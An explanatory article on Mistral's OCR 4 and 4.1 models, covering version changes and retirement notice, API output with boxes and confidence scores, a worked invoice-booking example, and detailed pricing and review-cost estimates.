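# Mistral OCR 4: pricing, self-hosting and Mistral's bid for the European back office

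## What Mistral OCR 4 is and what has happened to it since June 2026

Mistral OCR 4 is an optical character recognition (OCR) model from the French company Mistral AI. It takes a scan, PDF or office file and returns the machine-readable text of every page, along with the position and type of each element. Mistral released it on 23 June 2026 with support for 170 languages. The company sells the model as a hosted service, at a launch price of $4 per 1,000 pages, and also lets enterprise customers run it on their own machines. The hosted service no longer offers the June version, which OCR 4.1 has replaced.

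### Why paperwork holds up automation

A company's back office does the work that customers rarely see, such as booking invoices, filing contracts, settling claims, checking forms and maintaining the archive. Nearly all of this work starts with a document whose layout someone else chose. To book a supplier's invoice, for example, the accounting program needs the supplier's name, the invoice number and the total in separate fields. A scan contains only pixels, and even a PDF sent straight from the supplier's computer often contains little more than characters and their coordinates, with nothing to mark one number as the total and another as a phone number. A clerk therefore has to read the page and type the details into the program.

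Structured data is organised in predefined rows and columns, while emails, images and most documents are unstructured. VentureBeat explained this distinction in March 2025, when Mistral launched its first OCR model, and cited Mistral's figure that 90% of business information is unstructured. IDM's *Mistral OCR Claims to Outperform Google and Microsoft in Document Processing*, on the same launch, reported that about 90% of organisational data is in documents. These claims differ because some unstructured data, such as recorded phone calls, is not in documents. The 90% figure reached the press as launch publicity, and I would not base a business case on it.

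In VentureBeat's *Mistral launches OCR 3 to digitize enterprise documents, touts 74% win rate*, Mistral's chief revenue officer, Marjorie Janiewicz, described retail banks that still do much of the work of opening an account on paper, although they have to run identity and money-laundering checks on what that paper contains. A car insurance claim may combine photographs of the damage, a handwritten accident report and the policy. Software can route and even settle such a claim, but only after someone has turned the handwritten report into data. Hospitals have the same problem with admission forms and prescriptions.

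### From letter shapes to whole pages

Commercial OCR began in the 1950s, when David Shepard and his colleagues founded Intelligent Machines Research to sell the first machine. Reader's Digest was the first major customer, according to VentureBeat. Banks and oil companies followed, and IBM licensed the patents in 1959.

Classical OCR finds the lines of text, splits each line into characters and compares each character's shape with stored patterns. On clean print the text is often accurate, but most of the layout is lost. Two columns may come out interleaved, and a table can turn into a string of numbers with no sign of which column each one came from. Suppliers have since added machine learning to these products, so they are now harder to distinguish from the newer kind of OCR.

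Newer models start from the image of the whole page. Trained on a very large number of other pages, they generate a transcription using letters, words and layout together. They can use the context around a smudged word to work it out, and they can recognise headings and tables. The Next Web's *Mistral OCR 4 targets the enterprise back office* (2026) compared the older output to a flat block of words and OCR 4's output to a map on which every block has a label and a location. Those labels and locations matter when software has to act on a document. A program can summarise a contract from flat text, but filing it properly may require checking whether there is a signature, and where.

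This way of reading also changes the errors. Failed pattern matching tends to leave visible garbled text, such as a zero in the middle of a word, whereas a model that generates text can produce a clean, plausible sentence that is nowhere on the page. In the August 2026 forum thread *Mistral OCR 4.1*, opened by spelk, a user called SyneRyder reported that OCR 4.0 had invented whole sentences in the middle of a page, which were found only when a second AI model checked the transcript against the images. This is one user's experience and gives no error rate, but it does mean that skimming the output for typing errors is a poor check.

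Most customers use OCR 4 through an API, which lets their software send documents to the model and get results back. The model runs on Mistral's servers or those of a cloud company that resells it. Customers can also self-host, which means running the model on servers they control, so their documents don't go to Mistral or a reseller. OCR 4 fits in a single container, a package that includes everything the program needs to run the same way on any suitable server.

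A common reason to buy such a model is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model finds relevant passages in a company's files and answers from them. Scans must be transcribed before the model can search them, and an answer is easier to check when the system shows where on the page it came from.

Mistral describes OCR 4 as a tool for understanding documents. The company rules out using it for medical diagnosis, legal judgment, high-stakes financial decisions or work that needs an answer in real time.

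### Mistral and the models before OCR 4

Mistral AI, founded in 2023, develops general-purpose language models as well as specialised ones for coding and speech, and markets itself as Europe's sovereign alternative to American AI. Many of its models have open weights, meaning anyone may download the model files and run them under a published licence. Guillaume Lample, its co-founder and chief scientist, has argued in remarks quoted by VentureBeat that small models can handle the vast majority of business uses, especially after some tuning. The OCR models fit that view because they are compact and do one job.

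Mistral's *Changelog* dates the first model in the line, Mistral OCR, to 6 March 2025. It handled tables, equations and handwriting, kept headings and lists in place, and let users ask questions about a document through a language model. VentureBeat also listed a self-hosting option for this first model, meant for organisations with strict security needs.

OCR 2 followed on 22 May 2025, together with a feature called annotations. Customers define a format in advance, such as supplier, date and total, and get the document's contents back in that format. Annotations had an eight-page limit until January 2026. The Decoder's *Mistral's Document AI extracts text from documents and notes with high accuracy* covered the wider product, Document AI, which is still Mistral's name for the paid layer on top of OCR.

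Mistral released OCR 3 on 18 December 2025. It targeted material that OCR usually struggles to read, including cursive handwriting, notes written over printed forms, and skewed or low-resolution scans. The model could also rebuild tables with merged cells and return them as HTML, the markup language of web pages, to preserve their layout. It also let customers extract headers and footers separately.

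Mistral's earlier OCR models concentrated on clean text and tables. OCR 4 added the position and type of each block, along with confidence scores for the model's readings. Mistral says customers had asked for the positions more than any other feature. The list price per 1,000 pages rose from $1 for the first two models to $2 for OCR 3 and $4 for OCR 4.

### How OCR 4.1 replaced OCR 4.0

The June release had the identifier mistral-ocr-4-0. Customers can put an exact identifier in their software or use an alias, a name that Mistral points at whichever version it chooses. On launch day, Mistral pointed the alias mistral-ocr-latest at OCR 4.0.

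Twenty-three days later, on 16 July, Mistral released OCR 4.1 and switched both mistral-ocr-latest and mistral-ocr-4 to it. Software that used either name began getting results from the new model without any change to its code. OCR 4.1, which costs the same as OCR 4.0, became generally available on 31 August. On 29 September Mistral deprecated OCR 4.0, announcing that it would retire the model the next day, 99 days after its release.

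Mistral has published little about how the two versions differ. Its documentation page *OCR 4.1* repeats the description of the previous version, adds confidence scores for individual blocks, and gives no benchmark results. The test scores Mistral published in June are for the previous version, which customers can no longer call on its hosted service, so they are at best indirect evidence about the version now on sale.

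The speed of the change is hard to reconcile with Mistral's own rules. The August 2026 version of its *Model lifecycle policy* distinguishes public preview, when Mistral may change a model without announcing it, from general availability, when Mistral calls the model stable and makes no silent changes. Mistral promises one month's notice before it retires a preview model and six months' notice for a generally available one. The policy also reserves aliases such as mistral-ocr-latest for generally available models.

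OCR 4.1 was still in public preview in mid-August, a month after Mistral switched the aliases to it. For about six and a half weeks, customers using those aliases got a model that Mistral reserved the right to change without notice. Under the policy, the aliases should not have pointed to that model.

Mistral gave one day's public notice for OCR 4.0, less than either the one-month or the six-month period in its policy. No changelog entry records that the version became generally available, although its launch-day alias implies that it was, but the notice was too short in either case. The policy also commits Mistral to announcing a deprecation as soon as a replacement exists, which would have meant 16 July, or 31 August on a generous reading. An announcement on the later date would have given customers 30 days. Mistral may have warned some customers directly.

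Earlier versions fared better, judging by the Mistral retirement dates copied in *Mistral*, a page on ChangeRadar, which tracks changes to AI products.

| Version | Released | Deprecated | Retired | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | 6 March 2025 | 2 December 2025 | 31 December 2025 | 29 days |
| OCR 2 | 22 May 2025 | 27 February 2026 | 31 May 2026 | 93 days |
| OCR 3 | 18 December 2025 | No | No | |
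| OCR 4.0 | 23 June 2026 | 29 September 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 1 day |
| OCR 4.1 | 16 July 2026 | No | No | |

Mistral advises customers who want precise control to use an exact version identifier, because an alias can bring changes in behaviour and price. Yet the customers who did this with OCR 4.0 were the most exposed. They had one day to move, after which, under the policy, their requests would fail with an error. Customers on an alias kept working, though on a model they might never have tested. An exact identifier is still the better choice for a process that feeds an accounting system, because it protects against silent changes, but it doesn't stop Mistral from retiring the version. A buyer who needs six months to test a replacement should have that notice period written into the contract.

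In early December, Mistral's page for the old version, *OCR 4.0*, was still labelled "Deprecated" rather than "Retired". This is probably untidy record-keeping, since Mistral's *OCR 2* page has the same label months after that model's retirement date.

Mistral has released no newer OCR model since. Its October announcements covered speech models, a new flagship and models from other companies, and on 2 December 2026 the model list on its *OCR 3* page still showed OCR 4.1 as the latest OCR model. Mistral has retired OCR 4.0 but keeps OCR 3 generally available, at half the price, for existing integrations and production workloads.

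### Closed weights

Mistral is known for open models, but OCR 4 is not available for public download. LLM Reference's *Mistral OCR Models by MistralAI*, a third-party catalogue, lists the whole OCR family as proprietary. Mistral's documentation describes several of its other models as open-weight, but none of the OCR models. By contrast, when Mistral previewed its flagship, the far larger Mistral Large 4, in October 2026, it promised to publish the weights by the end of the month.

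Organisations that want to self-host OCR 4 must therefore contact Mistral, which offers self-managed deployment to enterprise customers. The container keeps documents on the customer's own servers, but running it requires an agreement with Mistral, whereas anyone can use an open-weight model under its licence.

When a supplier withdraws an open-weight model from its hosted service, customers can download the files and keep using it. Hosted customers of OCR 4.0 did not have that option. Mistral's lifecycle policy covers only its own hosted service, so a company that runs the container has to settle in its contract how long it may keep a version and who will support it. Microsoft Azure listed *mistral-ocr-4-0* separately in its catalogue in July 2026, and customers who buy it there need to check Microsoft's retirement dates as well as Mistral's.

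## What the system returns and how an invoice becomes a booked record

OCR 4 does only part of the work of booking an invoice. In a fictional example, a furniture maker in Lyon receives a one-page invoice from a supplier called Delcourt. Invoice D-2291 refers to purchase order 88213 and charges for 400 cardboard boxes at €1.85 each and 20 rolls of tape at €3.50 each. The goods come to €810.00, and VAT at 20% adds €162.00, for a total of €972.00. The invoice arrives as a scan, with a stamp partly covering the total.

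### Sending the invoice

The furniture maker's software sends the scan to Mistral's OCR API as a file or a link. An uploaded file can be up to 50 MB and 1,000 pages, according to Mistral AI's current documentation page, *Document AI OCR processor*. The service accepts PDFs, most image formats, and Word, PowerPoint and Excel files. If 30 pages of sales terms follow the invoice, the `pages` setting can limit processing to the first page, which the API counts as page 0.

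Other hosts set their own limits. Microsoft Azure lists only PDFs and images as input for OCR 4.0 and caps the output at 4,096 tokens (word fragments). If that cap applies to a whole request, the output can hold only a few dense pages, so Azure customers should test a long document before committing.

By default the response contains the text and the positions of any images, but no blocks or confidence scores. Customers have to request those.

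| Setting | Values | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `include_blocks` | true | Adds a list of blocks, each with its label, position and content |
| `confidence_scores_granularity` | page, block or word | Adds scores at that level, along with scores for the whole page |
| `table_format` | markdown or html | Returns tables separately, leaving a placeholder in the text |
| `extract_header`, `extract_footer` | true | Returns headers and footers in fields of their own |

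Block scores also require `include_blocks`. Mistral wrote in its launch post that every request returns boxes, block types and scores, which is misleading. They are optional according to both the documentation and Opper's *OCR*, a reseller's guide to OCR 4.1. OCR 3 accepts `include_blocks` but returns an empty list instead of an error, so a company that moves some work to this cheaper model could lose its boxes without noticing.

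Mistral's June launch post advertised support for 170 languages, while the documentation lists strong performance in "more than 40", and both can be true. French invoices are a safe case, but buyers with paperwork in less common languages should check the shorter list.

### What comes back

The response is in JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. For each page it contains the text in reading order, written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, lists and tables. If the furniture maker has asked for blocks and block scores, the entry for Delcourt's total might look like this:

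```json
{
  "type": "text",
  "top_left_x": 1040,
  "top_left_y": 1610,
  "bottom_right_x": 1490,
  "bottom_right_y": 1660,
  "content": "Total due: €912.00",
  "confidence_scores": {
    "average_content_confidence_score": 0.94,
    "minimum_content_confidence_score": 0.58,
    "block_type_confidence_score": 0.99
  }
}
```

The coordinates give two opposite corners of the bounding box, a rectangle around the block, measured in pixels on the page image. The response includes the size of that image, so software can scale the box to fit a screen.

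The amount is wrong because the stamp hides part of the 7 and the model has read it as a 1. The other characters are easy to read and keep the average score high, so only the minimum score clearly shows a problem. A company that checks only the averages would accept Delcourt's total. A sample page in Opper's guide has an average score of 0.97 and a minimum of 0.32.

The last score is for the label. OCR 4 has 13 labels. Six of them appear in the table below, and the other seven mark page headers, lists, captions, equations, code, references and asides. The labels describe the layout of any document, from an invoice to a physics paper, and none of them means "total" or "invoice number". Delcourt's page might produce these blocks:

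| Label | Content | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|
| image | (Delcourt's logo) | none |
| title | Invoice D-2291 | 0.99 |
| text | Date: 03/11/2026. Your order: 88213 | 0.97 |
| table | Boxes, tape, net amount and VAT | 0.96 |
| text | Total due: €912.00 | 0.58 |
| signature | (empty) | none |
| footer | Delcourt's address and bank details | 0.98 |

When OCR 4 detects a signature, it returns a block containing the signer's name if it is legible and an empty string if it is not. Programmers could mistake an empty block for a missing signature, so software that checks whether someone signed should look for the block and ignore its content.

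OCR 4's boxes are at paragraph level, and Delcourt's whole table gets a single box. The Next Web (2026) overstated their precision when it wrote that they show software exactly where each line sits. OCR 4 can score single words, but it locates them by their position in the text and gives no coordinates on the page. A single request returns either block scores or word scores, but not both.

Reading errors include more than misread characters. In a review of OCR 3, PyImageSearch, a programming tutorial site, warned that the model sometimes forced ordinary columns of text into a table. A table with shifted columns may put the right number under the wrong heading. The model can also skip a line, which the scores can't reveal because there is no text to score. Comparing the sum of the invoice lines with the net amount is a better way to find a missing line.

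### Filling in the fields

The accounting program still can't use these seven blocks, because it needs separate fields. The furniture maker can write its own code to find the fields, which is manageable for one supplier with a fixed layout but tedious for 500. It can instead use Document AI, at a higher price per page.

With Document AI the customer adds a schema to the same request, in a setting called `document_annotation_format`. A schema is a list of the wanted fields and the kind of value each should hold, such as text, a number or a choice from a fixed list. It can contain lists within lists, for example one entry per invoice line. OCR 4 reads the page first. The service then passes the text to a separate language model, mistral-small-2603, which fills in the schema. This is Mistral Small 4, a general-purpose model that Mistral released in March 2026. The result for Delcourt might be:

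```json
{
  "supplier": "Delcourt",
  "invoice_number": "D-2291",
  "invoice_date": "2026-11-03",
  "order_number": "88213",
  "net": 810.00,
  "vat": 162.00,
  "total": 912.00
}
```

The language model has filled in every field correctly from the text it received, but the total is still wrong. The model had little chance of detecting the 7 under the stamp. According to Mistral AI's *Annotations*, it receives the Markdown text and the first eight images that OCR 4 has cut out of the document, such as logos and charts, but not an image of the whole page.

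In an earlier version of Mistral AI's *Annotations*, the service converted every page of a PDF to an image and sent the images to a vision model, independently of the OCR. That model could have read the total directly from the image. This probably changed in January 2026, when Mistral announced improvements to document annotations and lifted the eight-page limit. Long documents became easier to process, but customers effectively lost a second reading of each page.

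The eight-image limit matters when a company scans a stack of invoices into one PDF. Some suppliers print their name only in the logo, which OCR 4 may treat as an image and leave out of the text. The second model might still read the name from the first eight logos, but it would not receive the ninth. Splitting the stack into separate files avoids this. The settings that move tables, headers and footers out of the main text are also worth testing, because bank details are often in the footer and the second model works from the main text.

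The second model can make mistakes even when the text is perfect. It may return the net amount as the total, or a delivery note number as the invoice number. It may read 03/11/2026 as 11 March instead of 3 November. If an invoice has no order number and the schema requires one, the model may make up a plausible one, so that field should be optional. Customers can reduce these errors by writing a description for each field, which the model treats as an instruction. A sensible description for the total would be "the final amount including VAT, copied as printed, never calculated". The `document_annotation_prompt` setting holds instructions for the whole document.

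A schema can't ensure that the extracted values are correct. *OCR*, from the documentation of Albert API, a French government service that runs Mistral's pipeline, describes a schema mode that guarantees valid JSON in the customer's format. The JSON would be valid whether the total was given as 912.00 or 972.00. Tiwari (2026) reported in *mistral doc ai 2505 gives null in the data annotation schema*, a question on a Microsoft forum, that an older version on Azure sometimes returned no fields, although the OCR text was fine. The PDFs each held five or six forms. One user's trouble with an old version is weak evidence about OCR 4.1, but the software should be able to handle an empty result.

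The second step, extracting fields from the text, may add little error. In a 2025 Hacker News comment, an OCR benchmark's developers reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted more than 99.7% of values correctly when given error-free text and a schema. They concluded that the remaining errors in their tests came from the OCR. An error rate of 0.3% per field would still affect up to one invoice in 50 when each has seven fields. The test used another company's model and the developers' own documents, so the result may not carry over to Mistral Small 4, but it suggests that the reading step deserves most of the attention.

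The two-model design is older than OCR 4. *Unlocking Document Understanding with Mistral Document AI in Microsoft Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2026) describes OCR 3 working with an earlier small model, mistral-small-2506. The request has a setting for the OCR model but none for the small model, so a customer who fixes the OCR version has no obvious way to fix the other. Rerunning a set of known invoices from time to time would help detect changes.

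Document AI can also describe the images in a document if the customer supplies another schema, in `bbox_annotation_format`. The service then makes an additional call to a vision model for each image. This can turn a chart in an annual report into data. On an invoice it would mostly produce descriptions of logos, so the furniture maker should leave it off.

### Using the boxes, labels and scores

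When the furniture maker's auditor asks where a booked amount came from, the accounting program could open the scan and highlight the relevant block if it stored the page number and box with the record. Document AI returns its fields as a single piece of JSON text, with no box or score attached to each value, as the response format from Albert API shows. So the customer's software has to search the blocks for the value and take the box from there.

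That search can miss a correct value, because the second model may have changed "3 novembre 2026" into "2026-11-03", which appears nowhere on the page. It can also find several matches, since the same amount may appear three times on an invoice with one item and no VAT. One solution is to add a second field to the schema for each important value and ask for the exact words from the document. If the software can't find those words in the OCR text, it should send the invoice to a person.

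Redaction, or blacking out confidential content, works well for anything that has its own block. For example, software can cover every signature in an archive without interpreting the text. Redaction is less precise within a block. If Delcourt's bank details share a footer with its address, the box covers both, and hiding only the account number requires another tool. The software must also delete the underlying text from the PDF, or a reader can copy it from beneath the black rectangle.

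For most back offices, the confidence scores offer the largest saving because they let clerks concentrate on doubtful items. Mistral AI's *Extract Data from Documents via Annotations*, a worked example for programmers, colours words red below 60% confidence, orange from 60% to 80% and yellow from 80% to 95%. These bands only determine the display colours, and a company should set its own thresholds after testing how well the scores predict errors on its documents. The example also still includes advice to split documents after eight pages, which has been out of date since January.

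With a threshold of 0.80, Delcourt's total would go to a clerk, who would see the highlighted block, look under the stamp and type in 972. The threshold would not catch a mistake by the second model, Mistral Small 4. If that model had chosen the net amount as the total, the OCR score for "€810.00" could still be 0.99, since OCR 4 had read it correctly. A simple check that the net amount and the VAT add up to the total would catch both errors, because 912 and 810 both fail it.

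### What the customer still has to build

After the clerk's correction, the furniture maker has an accurate copy of Delcourt's invoice but doesn't yet know whether it owes the money. To find out, its software has to look up order 88213 in the purchasing system and compare the quantities and prices, then check the warehouse records to see whether the goods arrived.

Suppose the order lists the boxes at €1.75 each. Delcourt has then overcharged by ten cents on each of 400 boxes, or €48 in total including VAT. Better OCR would not solve this problem, because the transcript already matches the scan. Someone in purchasing has to accept the new price or ask for a credit note.

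The company also needs to check that it hasn't already booked the invoice, because it can easily book one twice when a supplier emails a PDF and then sends a paper copy by post. It should also compare the bank account with the one on file for Delcourt. A fraudster can send a convincing invoice with a different account number, and OCR 4 will transcribe that number accurately and give it a high confidence score.

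A manager with the authority to spend €972 then approves the invoice. If the company has accepted the higher price, the accounting program books €810 as packaging costs and €162 as recoverable VAT, and records a debt of €972 to Delcourt. Someone has to decide which account and department to charge, since invoices rarely include that information.

Neither OCR 4 nor Document AI does any of this. Many accounting packages already handle matching and approval, which leaves only delivering the fields in the right format and dealing with the exceptions. A company without such a package faces a much larger project. Mistral's Workflows product links the steps of a process, and *OCR4 in Production* (Thomas, 2026), a webinar for developers, covered using OCR 4 inside it. Another session in the series promised a document-processing workflow in under 30 minutes. That may be enough for a demonstration,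 but connecting a real purchasing system, with its old supplier records and local exceptions, will take far longer.

### Recommended and excluded uses

In the launch post, Mistral recommends OCR 4 for processing invoices, filling in forms and checking compliance, especially in law, finance and healthcare. It also rules out safety-critical systems, but most of the uses it excludes, such as diagnosis and legal judgment, are in those same industries. The recommended and excluded uses differ in what happens to the text after the model reads it.

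A bank can use OCR 4 to copy the salary from a payslip into a loan application, a law firm can use it to find contracts without a signature block, and a hospital can use it to index old patient files. The model shouldn't decide on the loan. A lawyer should judge whether an unsigned contract is binding, and a doctor should make any diagnosis based on the patient files.

This distinction is harder to maintain when software acts on the text automatically. If the furniture maker pays every invoice that matches its order, the decision follows a fixed rule but still depends on the model's reading. Copying the dose from a handwritten prescription is riskier, because it involves no diagnosis but one wrong digit could injure a patient. Mistral doesn't define "high-stakes" by amount or type of document. A practical test is how much damage an unnoticed misreading could do, and whether anyone could reverse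 it. By that test, the furniture maker could reasonably automate small invoices that match an order, but a change of bank account should go to a person whatever the score.

The post excludes delay-sensitive work, yet it also quotes an engineer at Anaqua, which makes software for managing patents and trademarks, praising the model's pace in work "where speed is critical". The two are compatible if Anaqua needs to process many pages a day but can tolerate an occasional slow response. The same is true of invoice processing, but not of a checkout or an airport gate, where someone is waiting.

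The binding rules are narrower than the launch post's guidance. Mistral AI's *Usage Policy* (2025) prohibits giving professional advice on finance, law or health "without proper qualification", and Mistral can suspend accounts that break it. Reading invoices is clearly allowed. The policy doesn't apply to models run on a customer's own servers or a partner's infrastructure, so any restrictions on those customers would be in their own contracts.

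Mistral's commercial terms require customers always to verify output before relying on it and not to treat it as the "sole source of truth", according to an excerpt copied by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. If a clerk had to compare every field with the scan, most of the saving would disappear. Mistral promotes the confidence scores as a way to use human checkers efficiently, which implies that they will skip some pages. Automatically checking the arithmetic and comparing the invoice with the order is a reasonable way to verify routine invoices. But a furniture maker that pays the wrong amount because of a misread digit should expect to bear the loss.

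## Working out the bill on Mistral's hosted service

Reading Delcourt's one-page invoice with OCR 4.1 costs the furniture maker 0.4 US cents, or half a cent if Document AI also fills in the fields. Mistral's *Pricing* page lists OCR at $4 per 1,000 pages and Document AI at $5. The $2 OCR price Mistral announced at launch is the batch price, which applies only to jobs that can wait.

Mistral charges €3.50 per 1,000 pages, or €4.38 with Document AI. Paying in euros is cheaper than paying in dollars only while a euro costs less than about $1.14.

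Mistral charges the same for every page, however little is on it. If Delcourt attaches 30 pages of sales terms to a one-page invoice and the furniture maker sends all 31 pages through Document AI, processing costs 15.5 cents instead of half a cent. Using the `pages` setting to select only the invoice page should avoid the extra charge. Blank backs in a double-sided scan also count as pages, and setting the scanner to drop them avoids paying for them.

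### Waiting for the half price

In batch mode, the customer's software submits many requests as one job, which Mistral queues. Each request carries an identifier chosen by the customer, so the software can match the results to the documents. According to Mistral's *Batch Inference*, a job can hold up to a million requests if the customer uploads them as a file. Jobs with fewer than 10,000 requests don't need the file. Since one request can contain a document of many pages, even a large company could fit a month's paperwork into a single job.

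Batch results may take a day or longer. According to Mistral's API reference, each job has a default time limit of 24 hours, which the customer can change to anything from one hour to seven days. The limit only caps how long the job may run, so choosing one hour probably just makes it more likely to fail. Mistral offers no uptime guarantee for batch work. A job that runs out of time gets the status `TIMEOUT_EXCEEDED`, so the customer's software should check for it and resubmit any missing documents.

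Most supplier invoices can wait, because they are due weeks after they arrive. The furniture maker could submit each day's post in batch mode in the evening and pay the standard price only for urgent items, such as an invoice that offers a discount for paying by the next day. Batch mode suits an archive even better, since nobody is waiting for a particular page.

It is less clear whether the discount covers Document AI. Mistral's launch post lists the 50% discount for plain OCR but gives only the $5 price for Document AI. However, the FAQ on Mistral's *Pricing* page describes batch processing as half price in general, and a batch job accepts any request the OCR service normally accepts, including one with a schema, so Document AI probably costs $2.50 per 1,000 pages in batch mode. For a budget, $5 is the safer figure until the buyer has checked the actual charge by running 1,000 pages with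 a schema in batch mode.

A company can also do the second step itself by sending the OCR text to Mistral Small 4, the model that Document AI uses. Mistral charges $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens for that model. Suppose each page has 1,000 tokens of text, the schema and instructions add 500, and the answer takes 200. Extracting the fields from 1,000 pages would then cost about 35 cents, compared with the extra dollar for Document AI.

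At a million pages a month, this saves about $650, which won't pay for much of a programmer's time. A better reason to do it is that the company can choose the exact version of the second model, or use a different model. In batch mode, the company would have to wait for two jobs instead of one.

Mistral separately prices Libraries, a tool that lets AI agents search a company's uploaded documents. OCR costs $3 per 1,000 pages there, indexing costs $1 per million tokens, and each tool call costs one cent. A million pages of 500 tokens each would cost $3,500 to load, and every 100,000 calls would add $1,000. Mistral doesn't specify in its price list which OCR version the $3 price covers, so companies that need OCR 4's boxes or scores should use the OCR service directly.

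### Four times the price in 15 months

The first Mistral OCR model cost $1 per 1,000 pages, and batch mode processed almost twice as many pages for the same price, according to Data Phoenix's *Mistral AI launched a new OCR API that processes PDFs*. Mistral kept the $1 price for OCR 2 and charged $3 per 1,000 pages with annotations, a feature it now sells as part of Document AI.

| Version | Launch | Standard price per 1,000 pages | With annotations |
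|---|---|---|---|
| OCR | March 2025 | $1 | Not yet available |
| OCR 2 | May 2025 | $1 | $3 |
| OCR 3 | December 2025 | $2 | $3 |
| OCR 4.0 | June 2026 | $4 | $5 |
| OCR 4.1 | July 2026 | $4 | $5 |

The standard price quadrupled in 15 months, and the whole increase came in the little more than six months between the launches of OCR 3 and OCR 4. OCR 4's batch price is the same as OCR 3's standard price, so a customer who upgraded and accepted slower batch processing would pay the same as before.

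The price of OCR with annotations has risen by two-thirds since May 2025, less than the price of plain OCR. Mistral has cut the surcharge for annotations from $2 to $1 per 1,000 pages. The annotated price is the more relevant comparison for a company that wants to book invoices.

Some customers may have paid the latest price increase without choosing to upgrade. Before the June launch, Mistral listed the alias `mistral-ocr-latest` under OCR 3, at $2 per 1,000 pages. When the alias moved to OCR 4.0, the monthly bill for a company processing a million pages a month through it would have risen from $2,000 to $4,000. A spending alert would show the increase sooner than the monthly invoice.

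A year after launching OCR 3, Mistral still sells it for $2, or $3 with annotations. So far Mistral has raised prices by releasing new versions, and customers who fixed their version at OCR 3 have kept their price. That protection ends when Mistral retires the model, so a contract that fixes the notice period should also fix the price.

OCR 3 is still a sensible, cheaper choice for plain text if it reads the company's documents well enough. It supports batch mode, and VentureBeat reported a 50% batch discount when OCR 3 launched, which brings the price down to $1. It lacks OCR 4's labelled and located blocks, which a company needs if it wants to highlight the source of a booked amount, but not if it only wants to search old reports by keyword.

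It is best to decide whether the blocks are needed before processing a large archive. Ten million pages cost $10,000 with OCR 3 in batch mode and $20,000 with OCR 4.1. A company that chooses OCR 3 and later finds it needs the blocks would pay for both runs, $30,000 in total.

### Surcharges

Mistral charges 10% more for regional processing, which sends requests to servers in the EU or the US. Mistral's *Regional inference* applies this surcharge to several kinds of token but doesn't mention pages, the unit in which Mistral bills OCR. Resale prices suggest that it applies to pages as well. The reseller Opper charges $0.0044 per page for OCR 4.1 on its EU route and $0.004 on its global one. Opper's *Mistral OCR 3* lists $0.0022 and $0.002, the same 10% gap. Opper's global prices match Mistral's list prices, so it is probably passing on Mistral's surcharge rather than adding its own.

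OCR 4.1 with guaranteed EU processing should therefore cost $4.40 per 1,000 pages, or $5.50 with Document AI. The surcharge is small, but the regional endpoints don't offer batch mode. A European company that would otherwise have used batch mode at $2 per 1,000 pages would pay $4.40, an increase of 120%.

A much larger surcharge applies to the Priority Tier, which moves a customer's requests ahead of others when Mistral's servers are busy. Mistral's *Priority Tier* page sets the price at 1.75 times the standard rate. The page again refers only to tokens, and it says the service is for "completion requests", in which a model generates text from a prompt, so OCR may not be eligible. Customers have to arrange access with Mistral in advance and can check eligibility then. If OCR is eligible at the same multiple, it would cost $7 per 1,000 pages, or $8.75 with Document AI. Requests above the agreed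 limit fall back to the standard service.

The Priority Tier comes with a 99.5% uptime guarantee, which allows about 3.6 hours of downtime in a 30-day month. The standard tier has no guarantee. In November, Opper's page showed 99.90% uptime for OCR 4.1 over the previous 30 days, or about 43 minutes of downtime. That figure covers only one month and relies on the supplier's own status reports. Even so, a back office that can wait a few hours to process its invoices has little reason to pay 75% more for the Priority Tier.

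In August 2026 Mistral's price list also included "Enterprise APIs", a package of regional processing controls, service guarantees, higher usage limits and premium support. The package added 75% to the list price of "select APIs", which Mistral didn't name. The Italian version of Mistral's *Pricing* page still advertised the package on 23 October, but without a percentage. The missing percentage is weak evidence of a price cut, because an Italian version from before OCR 4's launch didn't have one either.

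The package and the Priority Tier have the same 75% surcharge and overlapping benefits, so they may be two descriptions of one service. A buyer should ask Mistral whether the package includes OCR and whether its price already covers regional processing. If Mistral charged separately for priority and regional processing and compounded the two surcharges, Document AI would cost $9.63 per 1,000 pages.

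### A million pages a month

The table applies these prices to a company that processes a million pages a month. The last column shows which prices Mistral lists and which a buyer should confirm first.

| Service | Per 1,000 pages | Per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR 4.1, batch | $2.00 | $2,000 | Listed |
| OCR 4.1, standard | $4.00 | $4,000 | Listed |
| OCR 4.1, EU processing | $4.40 | $4,400 | Inferred from resale prices |
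| OCR 4.1, priority or enterprise | $7.00 | $7,000 | Only if OCR is eligible |
| Document AI, batch | $2.50 | $2,500 | Only if the discount applies |
| Document AI, standard | $5.00 | $5,000 | Listed |
| Document AI, EU processing | $5.50 | $5,500 | Inferred from resale prices |
| Document AI, priority or enterprise | $8.75 | $8,750 | Only if Document AI is eligible |

Few companies would pay the same rate for every page. If 800,000 of the pages can wait and the other 200,000 can't, plain OCR costs $2,400. Limiting Document AI to pages that need fields extracted, such as invoices but not delivery photographs, also lowers the bill. The public price list has no volume discount, but a customer spending $60,000 a year on Document AI has reason to ask for one.

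For a small company these differences hardly matter. The furniture maker might receive 2,000 pages of invoices a month, which would cost $10 to process with Document AI. Batch mode would save it at most $5, so it should choose whichever method is easier to set up. A trial of 5,000 pages would cost $25.

### The cost of checking

The model's fee leaves out the clerks who check doubtful pages. Their monthly cost is easy to estimate:

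**Review cost = pages × share reviewed × minutes per reviewed page × hourly labour cost ÷ 60**

The hourly cost should include the employer's taxes and social contributions as well as the wage. Suppose the company reviews 5% of its million pages, each review takes one minute, and a clerk costs $30 an hour. Checking those 50,000 pages takes 833 hours, enough work for five to six full-time clerks. It costs $25,000, five times the standard Document AI bill.

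These numbers are illustrative, and the 5% share reviewed is the hardest to guess because it depends on the company's documents, its confidence threshold and how many invoices fail the arithmetic check. But at one minute per reviewed page, the company spends more on clerks than on the model once it reviews more than 1% of its pages. A minute of a clerk's time costs 50 cents, as much as Document AI charges for 100 pages.

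This changes the choice between OCR 3 and OCR 4.1. With annotations, the newer model costs an extra $2,000 a month at this volume. The company recovers that amount if clerks review 4,000 fewer pages a month, which means reducing the share reviewed from 5% to 4.6%. Even with the share still at 5%, the company would save about $4,200 a month if highlighting the doubtful block on the scan cut the average review from 60 seconds to 50. OCR 3 can't supply the box needed for that highlight.

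The same calculation gives a reason not to save money by leaving more pages unchecked. A lower confidence threshold sends fewer pages to the clerks and reduces the calculated monthly cost, but the formula doesn't count the errors that get through. A clerk can take an hour to trace and correct a wrong payment, which costs $30, as much as reviewing 60 pages.

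## Deciding where documents may be processed

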